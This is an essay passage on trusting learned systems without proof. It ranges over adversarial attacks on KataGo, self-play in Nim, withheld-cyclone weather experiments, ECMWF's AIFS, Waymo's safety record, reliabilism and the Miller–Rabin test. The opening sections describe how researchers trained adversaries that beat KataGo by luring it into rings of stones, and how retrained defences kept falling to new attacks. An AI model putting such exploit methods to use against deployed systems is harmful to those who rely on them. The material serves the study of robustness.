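
KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days. It chooses moves by searching ahead from the current position, using a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Self-play seems like good preparation for unfamiliar play because the opponent is always trying to win, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

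In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze the Go program KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it made only legal moves. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

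The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won about 96% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program examining ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

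The attacking program wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness.

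A comment under *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation. A network could judge whether a group of stones is safe by passing a count of the adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so self-play would do little to train the network to use the correct but more complicated rule. Ordinary games would almost never contain a ring that exposes the error, but the adversary can build one in nearly every game, so KataGo's failure rate depends on its opponent.

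### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version using little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version, even though KataGo was using much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In each of nine rounds, they trained an adversary to find an attack, then trained KataGo against it. They also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. For every defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program.

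| Defence | New adversary's wins | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, late 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same, with more attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

All four attacks in the table use rings, which differ mainly in their size and in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training on some of them did not protect KataGo from the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack beat the late-2023 version in 91% of games, but only when KataGo searched much less.

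The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Surviving all known attacks is weak evidence of safety here, because every defended program had passed or nearly passed that test before a new adversary beat it.

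### Nim, where the right answer has a formula

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so researchers can prove that a program has a weakness only by beating it. In Nim, perfect play is known, so they can check every move. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A winning move leaves an even number of ones in every column when the pile sizes are written in binary, because the player who moves next will then lose against perfect play.

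With piles of 1, 2 and 4, or 001, 010 and 100 in binary, every column contains a single one. The only winning move, out of seven possible, is to take one object from the pile of 4. This leaves 001, 010 and 011, where every column has an even number of ones.

The proof is another induction. A move from an all-even position changes one pile, so it makes at least one column odd. From any other position, some move makes every column even. The final position, with no objects left, is all even. A player who leaves an all-even position once can therefore do so on every later turn until the objects run out.

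In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program to play Nim using the self-play method of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system on which KataGo's training is based. The program learned to play well on small boards, but progress slowed severely as the boards grew, and adjusting the training settings barely helped. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds a correct move in every position. A champion may play badly in positions that never arise in its own games.

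Nim is difficult for a network to learn because the formula for who wins depends on every pile. With three piles of up to seven objects, knowing the sizes of two piles doesn't help predict the winner. Whatever those sizes are, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the third pile makes the position a loss for the player to move. A network therefore can't improve by picking up partial clues, as it can in Go, where part of the board usually gives some idea of who is winning.

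Networks can still represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were set directly from the formula, without training. A program checked the network from all 448 winning positions in the three-pile game, against every possible reply, and the network never lost. The same approach gave exact play in Wythoff's game, which has a different formula, but only with a table with an entry for every position, so a closed-form rule does not always lead to a compact network.

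*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that leading language models also play Nim almost perfectly, and suggests that the short formula makes the game easier for them. They have probably read the formula, so they don't need to discover it through play.

Self-play can succeed on one board and fail on a very similar one. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces out of a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner square loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares an AlphaZero program's play with exact calculations. The recorded play was perfect on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, but on a 9-by-10 board, whose size lies between them, the first mistake typically came at the start. On a square board, a player can win by leaving only one row and one column, meeting at the poisoned square, and then copying the opponent's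 moves. No such plan works on a 9-by-10 board.

### Withheld cyclones

Weather models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove a kind of event from the training data and see whether the model can still predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. For two more versions, they removed these storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

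The version trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them. For global weather as a whole, however, it was about as accurate as the version trained on all the data. An ordinary held-out test, which averages over the whole world and many days, would therefore not have revealed this failure.

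The versions trained without strong storms from only one region showed some skill at forecasting them there, evidently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs indirectly indicate location, which the network could have associated with storm strength. The experiment covers one model and one kind of event, but the researchers expect similar results for other models because they learn in similar ways.

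Evidence from models trained on complete data is mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that another network, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare storms that turn suddenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones and found that the ones in operational use improved on physics-based forecasts in several respects.

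### Answers that vary from try to try

A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. For example, a model might answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on every one of several tries.

The model fails on only about 3% of single tries, but it fails at least once on 14% of the questions. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however often testers repeated the test. On the 14% it sometimes fails, it still succeeds about four times in five, so a test with one try per question would count most of them as solved.

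A language model's behaviour can also depend on how a request describes the task. Repeating one prompt cannot reveal this, so testers would have to vary the description while keeping the task the same.

### Which tests would have found the failures

VeLO had difficulty with large models and FourCastNet with strong storms, and in both cases the inputs were outside the range of the training data. More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed these problems, because those tests contained few or no such inputs. Engineers who know the training data can list the ways in which new inputs might exceed it, such as model size, run length or storm strength, and test those cases. For an optimiser, they can also add a safeguard that falls back on a classical method.

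The ring positions in Go were unfamiliar too, but KataGo's developers had no obvious reason to put them on such a list. An opponent had to search for a weakness to find them. Such weaknesses matter more when someone could profit from a failure, as in the example of the bank whose loan program has a hidden backdoor. They matter less for an optimiser working on ordinary problems, because nobody designs those problems to make it fail.

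Self-play can also fail on the game it practises, as it did in Nim, without a change of source or a special opponent. Researchers could measure this failure exactly because they had the formula for Nim. Repeating questions exposes inconsistent answers. It is harder to test for behaviour that depends on how a request describes the task, because a long record under one description may not apply under another. An evaluation can also change the behaviour, so testers would need to make it resemble real use in every respect that affects the model, and they may not know what those respects are.

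Where transfer succeeded, the new cases mostly combined things that training had covered. FourCastNet's training data included strong storms and the Atlantic, but no strong Atlantic storms. Celo2's rescaling makes an update to a large model resemble an update to a small one. This suggests that transfer is more likely when new cases combine or resemble training cases, but that rule is hard to apply in advance because people and networks can differ in which cases they treat as alike. Go players regard the ring attacks as minor variations on a single trick, but a program trained against nine versions of it still lost to the next one.

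## Weather models and driverless cars deployed on their record

Weather services and the taxi company Waymo have deployed learned systems without a proof that they work correctly. The evidence came from comparing the weather models with the earlier physics-based forecasts and the cars with human drivers.

### Forecasting without the equations

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature and humidity in each cell change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs such a model, the IFS, with cells about 9 kilometres across. Its learned model, the AIFS, uses a neural network instead of solving physical equations. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now. The program then feeds this output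 back in to get the state six hours later, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The network first learned to predict six hours ahead, using a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. It then trained on forecasts built from its own predictions, in runs that grew from one six-hour step to 12, or three days. Longer forecasts therefore go beyond the run length it trained on, much as long runs do for a learned optimiser. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one GPU. ECMWF (2025) puts the energy use at about a thousandth of the physical model's.

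The IFS has no proof of accuracy either. It solves physical equations approximately, from imperfect measurements, and forecasters trust it because of its scores. The equations do give it some physical consistency, which a network lacks by default. An early AIFS, for example, sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues passed the rainfall output through a ReLU, which guarantees that it is never negative, whatever the weights are. The ReLU also improved the forecasts, and most of the gain in rainfall skill disappeared when they retrained the network without it.

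### How forecasts earn a record

Every forecast can be scored within days. ECMWF compares it with readings from weather stations and balloons, and with the "analysis", a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations. The choice of reference can affect the scores, because ECMWF produces the analysis partly with its physical model. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the learned forecasts can look worse than the physical ones over the first days when scored against the analysis, but not against observations.

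The AIFS ran four times a day from October 2023, with public forecasts, and became operational beside the IFS, a physical model, on 25 February 2025. By then it had produced about 2,000 trial forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues also tested the new version on the whole of 2023, a year outside its training data. Its medium-range forecasts were 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS, so its six-day forecast was about as good as the IFS forecast for five to five and a half days. A second version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July 2025.

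The table compares the AIFS with the IFS. The results come from Moldovan and colleagues, from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* and, for the 2026 version of the AIFS, from *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues.

| What is forecast | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, medium range | Errors 5–15% smaller |
| Rain | About 10% better overall, but too little heavy rain |
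| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially better |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Worse, because the storms are too weak |
| Cloud cover | Too few clear or fully overcast skies |
| Wave height (2026 version) | Errors about 10% smaller |

Several of these weaknesses come from the training objective, which for the single-forecast version is the mean squared error. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 mm in both places, so its squared errors add up to 400 on average. For a forecast of 10 mm in both towns, they always add up to 200. Training therefore favours a forecast of moderate rain in both towns, even though that will not happen. The 51-forecast version trains on a different score, which rewards realistic variety among the forecasts.

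Even the smoother version can predict some events with no close precedent. In January 2025 it forecast a record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. Moldovan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not outweigh the experiment in which a network trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. Brocker et al. (2026) find the overall scores of learned models very promising, but argue that nobody has yet assessed the models' forecasts in enough depth.

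The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in June 2025. A Google DeepMind model has since made three-day forecasts about as good as two-day forecasts used to be, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to Louisiana, but the DeepMind model correctly pointed to Florida from the start. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admits he is uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer. The centre deals with this by blending learned and physical models and leaving the final decision to a human specialist. This is sensible because individual models can change their predicted track sharply from one run to the next.

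### Why the physical model still runs

The AIFS cannot yet work without the IFS. The physical model helps to produce the historical data that the network trains on and the analysis from which each forecast starts. The IFS also has finer detail and does better on heavy rain and cyclone strength. ECMWF describes its aim in 2026 as combining the two approaches, not replacing physical modelling. Running both also helps anyone who has to issue a warning, because the two models fail in different ways and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look more closely.

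### Miles without a death

Driving produces far fewer informative events. In 2016 the RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet with no deaths needs

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

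Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer. At the human rate, there are about 100 deaths in 9 billion miles, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by ten in either direction. A fleet that is 20% safer would have about 80 deaths over that distance, which is only just distinguishable from 100. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

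Waymo deployed its cars on a small scale first and gathered the evidence in service. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation.

### What Waymo's record has settled

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using police reports and local mileage. It counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided for various outcomes, and the other numbers below follow from those two. The intervals are approximate and account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

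| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

Chance cannot explain any of these differences. Three serious crashes are few, but they are informative because the human benchmark is 58.

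The data do not yet settle whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. The benchmark is also uncertain, because that rate covers all American roads and Waymo's figures cover only city streets. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to have fewer fatal ones too, provided the two have similar causes. A rare fault that appeared only at high speed would make serious crashes a poor guide to fatal ones.

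The main doubt about the other rows concerns the benchmark. People often fail to report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries. Clubic gives the correction as 32%. Without it, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the difference.

An outside study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. Clubic adds that there were 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure, but that in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people did. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that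 federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports other critics' objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so some of the gap may reflect good sensors and automatic braking rather than better driving decisions. This matters to someone judging the software, or deciding whether to buy a new car with automatic braking instead, but less to a pedestrian, who faces whatever traffic is on the road. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures can work as public relations and draw attention away from unusual cases and minor incidents.

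### Failures that injury counts miss

Events in late 2025 and 2026 support Koopman's point. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. These incidents barely affect the injury statistics, because passing a stopped bus usually harms nobody. People still regard it as a serious failure, and if a car hit a child this way, they would see the whole record differently.

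Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). After further incidents, California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two more recalls. One concerned the closed lanes, where the company knew of no collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

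In both cases the system performed well on average but handled a particular situation badly. Crash statistics from city streets are also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where higher speeds make a mistake more likely to kill.

### Why experience taught more in one field than the other

The AIFS makes about 1,460 forecasts a year, and each can be scored at thousands of places. These scores are far from independent, because neighbouring places and consecutive days have similar weather, but a year still covers every season in every region. Most miles of driving reveal almost nothing about safety because crashes are rare. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once in 260,000 miles and a serious one about once in 4.7 million, while a death occurs about once in 92 million. Because injuries are so much more common than deaths, the evidence on injuries was convincing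 years before the evidence on deaths could be.

Feedback is also more complete for weather models than for driverless cars. Stations record the temperature whether or not the forecast was right. A crash is hard to miss, but an illegal pass goes unrecorded unless someone sees it. In Austin, the school district kept count of the illegal passes.

A single failure is also harder to catch in driving than in forecasting. A bad forecast can do great harm if people act on it, but forecasters have hours to compare it with other models. A driverless car has a second or two to correct a mistake, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over. The fallback in driving works more slowly and applies to whole categories of situation, as when California closed the freeways to Waymo. It limits how often a fault can recur but doesn't protect the first people who encounter it.

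Road layouts and police practices vary between cities, unlike the laws of physics that govern the weather. Traffic also reacts to a car, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's record comes from driving on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. The record is good evidence about further driving on roads of that kind.

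### When the software or its surroundings change

A model's track record applies to the version that was tested. The version of AIFS that became operational at ECMWF in February 2025 included new variables, such as soil moisture, that the trial version lacked. It performed very well at first, but then its forecasts began to show small patches of rain under clear skies, day after day in the same few places, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, calls this "Rain Pox" and explains that the network had learned a false link in which soil moisture affects rainfall, and that an update to the physical model had changed the soil moisture values in the starting conditions.

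ECMWF fixed the fault by retraining the network with the weight on soil moisture cut by a factor of 100. The corrected model had about the same overall skill as the faulty one, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, so nobody could have found the problem from the average score.

A larger change came in May 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the physical model again. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested the effect beforehand by using the new analysis to start two months of forecasts with several learned models. The physical model's forecasts improved. FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather were largely unaffected, but the AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora all became less accurate, although their weights had not changed. For the AIFS, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. These were the three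 models that developers had fine-tuned on recent analyses. Fine-tuning had made them more accurate by fitting them more closely to one data source, which also made them more sensitive to changes in that source.

ECMWF therefore released a retrained version, AIFS v2, on the same day as the upgrade. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that they had only five months of data from the new system. Finishing the training on those months alone worked poorly, and mixing them with older data worked better. The new version still did up to 30% worse than its predecessor on Arctic temperatures when each was compared with its own analysis, probably because the training data included too little of the new treatment of snow on sea ice.

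Forecasters can cope with such changes because they can test a new version of a model on past weather. Two forecasts a day for a year, at two and a half minutes each, take about 30 hours on a single GPU, so a new version can build up a year's record over a weekend. The test is fair because forecasts do not affect the weather. However, it covers only the conditions in the archive, and an archive from 2023 does not contain the soil moisture values of 2025.

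A new version of driving software cannot get a full record this way. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data, but if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording does not show how the driver behind would have responded. To estimate that response, they need a simulator and have to trust its model of how other people behave.

Waymo's software changed over the years it took to drive 271 million miles. If an update were so extensive that only the latest quarter counted, the record would shrink to about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. If Waymo had none, the 95% upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 28% of the human rate, which is still a strong result. But a quarter with no deaths would be consistent with a death rate more than five times the human one.

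Nobody treats an update as a completely new system, and most updates change little. How much of the old record still applies depends on other evidence, such as an analysis of what changed and tests aimed at those changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, makes a related argument in reply to Kalra and Paddock: as with other software, confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the developers could justify beforehand. Later work by the same researchers allows for changes in the car or how people use it.

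The school-bus fault shows why engineers should not assume that an update helped. Waymo said it finished installing a fix in all the affected cars in November 2025. A year later, American regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the known violations had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That citation-free period of about eight months includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

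## Whether reliability without proof justifies belief

Forecasters use the AIFS although nobody can follow how it predicts next week's weather from today's. Philosophers disagree about what could justify believing the output of such a system.

Paul Humphreys named the problem epistemic opacity in 2004. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes his remark that many simulations are opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". He later defined opacity relative to a person, so that a process is opaque to anyone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right.

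A person could check any single step of Celo2's small network by hand and still not know why the rule works on a billion-parameter model or where it will fail. Doboszewski and Elder also cite Eric Winsberg's definition of opacity, which covers this case because it counts a model as opaque if its users do not fully understand why it succeeds and fails.

### Justification through reliability

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs. It explains how people could know things by sight before anyone understood the retina. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computers in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) quotes their principle, which is essentially that a belief is justified if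 it results from a reliable computer simulation, so nobody has to follow the simulation's steps for the belief to be justified.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the principle to algorithms in general, including neural networks. For Durán, an algorithm is reliable if it has a lasting tendency to give true outputs most of the time, so a lucky streak is not enough. This is a low standard by engineering measures, since a flight controller that works on 99% of flights would meet it even though no airline could use it.

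The theory makes reliability itself the source of justification, but someone deciding whether to use a system needs evidence that it is reliable. Durán groups the evidence under three headings:

- Technical performance includes low error rates, agreement with measurements, formal verification and the past success of the methods used.
- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates accepted theories and the knowledge of experts in the field.
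- Social assessment includes replication, debate and acceptance by the relevant communities.

Evidence under the same headings can count against a system. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software faults. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to limit the harm. Durán considers no single sign decisive and admits to having no complete answer to how to weigh conflicting signs.

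One of Durán's examples is meant to show that accuracy is not enough to justify belief. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that its outputs still do not justify any belief about anyone, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not account for.

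A strict reliabilist could reply that it would be odd to call the network unreliable if it were right about 95% of new faces. The stronger objection is that 1,850 photographs cannot establish that accuracy, and Durán doubts it would hold on a larger and more varied set. Background knowledge matters because it helps people judge whether a result will hold for new cases.

### Whether a track record is enough

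Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting a network, but denies that its past success alone can justify that trust. One reason is that training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use, so scientists cannot tell from the scores how theirs will behave.

The other reason is that rare events can be far more extreme than anything in the test data. After 1,000 cases, the chance that the next is at least ten times as extreme as the worst so far is below 10⁻²⁰⁰ if the sizes follow a bell curve, but about 1 in 10,000 if they follow a "fat-tailed" distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size x is 1/x.

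People trust a mercury thermometer because of its track record and because a physical law links the expansion of mercury to temperature. They trust a calculator because it carries out a known procedure. Duede argues that a trained network has no comparable support and that trusting it also differs from trusting a human expert, so philosophers need a new account of that trust.

This argument is convincing where nobody knows what cases will arise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which the test set is large and future cases come from the same distribution. The test results are then a good estimate of future performance, whether or not anyone understands the network. Small learned optimisers can meet both conditions, and their users can often check each answer. Duede agrees that opacity does not matter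 when people can verify the output independently. But checking one answer does not establish that the next run will succeed.

### Which record applies to the next case

Suppose a diagnostic system is wrong about 1% of all patients but 30% of those over 90. A doctor with a 92-year-old patient has to decide which figure to use. The doctor could also narrow the group further, to 92-year-olds with diabetes and so on, until it contained only this patient and the system had no track record for it. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Hatherley points out that it also affects comparisons, since a system can be more reliable than doctors across a whole country but less reliable in one town, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

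Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. In one example, IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded with cancer patients in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar failure in cosmology. A network trained on simulated galaxies could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation program, and because the network was opaque, researchers could not easily find out why.

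One response is to trust an opaque method only under certain conditions. Its training data should cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers should keep track of biases in how they built the method. They should first test it on problems whose answers other methods have already established. On other problems, they should accept its results only when independent methods agree.

One project that meets these conditions used a network to look for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. The network, trained on trails that volunteers had identified, found 2,487 new candidates, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or about two thirds. The reliable method was therefore the network together with the astronomers. The conditions are sensible, but they justify trust mainly where someone could check the answer by other means, and a driverless car has to act on its output before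 anyone can check it.

### Hume's problem and the problem of updates

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic does not guarantee that it will, because the idea that nature might change contains no contradiction. Past experience cannot establish it either, because relying on experience already assumes that the future will be like the past.

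Hume's problem of induction applies equally to the belief that a bridge will hold tomorrow and to the equations of flight on which a verified drone controller depends, so it gives no special reason to doubt learned systems. Reliabilists add that a process can justify beliefs if it is in fact reliable, even if no one has solved Hume's problem. That answer is less useful to an engineer, who still has to find out which processes are reliable. In practice, engineers need to look for specific reasons why the next cases might differ from the last ones.

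An update to the system is one such reason. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals could also get different diagnoses on the same day if each had retrained its copy on local patients. The newer answer is not necessarily the better one. Updates can also harm a system's users, who have learned when to trust it. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint accuracy of people and software dropped sharply after an update, until the users adjusted.

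A reliabilist can reply that we should judge the developer's whole practice of training, testing and releasing software, much as readers trust a newspaper whose articles are new every day. This is reasonable if the practice has a record of its own. People would then need to count how often updates have made the software worse, as well as how often the current version is right.

### Right answers from the wrong structure

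Durán mentions that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets accurately. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect prediction would not show that a model works the way the world does. A perfectly accurate explanation of the model would not help, since it would describe only the model. To learn how the world works, researchers need other evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself.

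Oh and Jin concede that none of this matters for prediction. Someone can be justified in believing a forecast without knowing why it is right. But knowing why matters as soon as conditions change or someone intervenes. A barometer can predict storms very well, but holding its needle still will not prevent one. The false link between soil moisture and rain in the AIFS did no visible harm until an update to the physical model changed the soil moisture values.

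### Proof by random trial

Mathematics is a good test of reliabilism because mathematicians normally demand proof, and some of their methods offer reliability instead. The best-known is a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd, and then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1.
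2. Calculate a to the power d, then square the result s − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time.
3. If the first number in this list is 1, or any number in it is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is certainly not prime.

A prime n always passes the Miller–Rabin test. Squaring the last remainder in the test's list would give 1, by a theorem of Fermat's, and for a prime the only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and n − 1. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, fails the test with a = 2. Since 560 is 2⁴ × 35, the list starts with the remainder of 2³⁵ on division by 561, and each later entry is the remainder of the previous one squared. This gives 263, 166, 67, 1. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, which could not happen if 561 were prime.

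Rabin proved that for every odd composite number (one that is not prime), at least three quarters of the possible choices of a expose it. A composite number therefore survives k independent random choices with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 50 rounds this is below 10⁻³⁰, surely less than the chance that the computer made an undetected error. (The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested.)

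Fifty successes in an ordinary test support only a 6% bound on the failure rate, by the 3/n rule. Rabin's test does far better because a theorem guarantees that every composite number fails often. It works even for the least favourable number, because the tester supplies the randomness and needs no assumptions about where the number came from. Engineers have no such theorem for learned systems. If every faulty Go program lost three quarters of its games against random opponents, a few dozen games would have exposed KataGo's weakness.

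Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject such evidence entirely. They accept long proofs that may well contain mistakes, and the chance of error in Rabin's test can be made much smaller. Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that a proof is transferable, meaning that an expert can be convinced by considering its steps alone, without trusting its author. A record of Rabin's test is not transferable. For example, ten of the 560 choices of a let 561 pass, and a dishonest author could publish those ten and say they were random.

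Readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers, but that produces new evidence instead of checking the old. Fallis answered in 2011 that transferability serves the community's goals but cannot explain a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. Transferability is an advantage of proof, but the lack of it does not make a number that has passed 50 honestly run rounds any less likely to be prime.

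### Conjectures that held for every number anyone checked

Numerical evidence for a conjecture resembles a learned system's track record, because no theorem establishes how often a false conjecture would fail numerical tests.

| Conjecture | Cases checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| π(x) < li(x) | Every x from 2 to 10¹⁹ | False |
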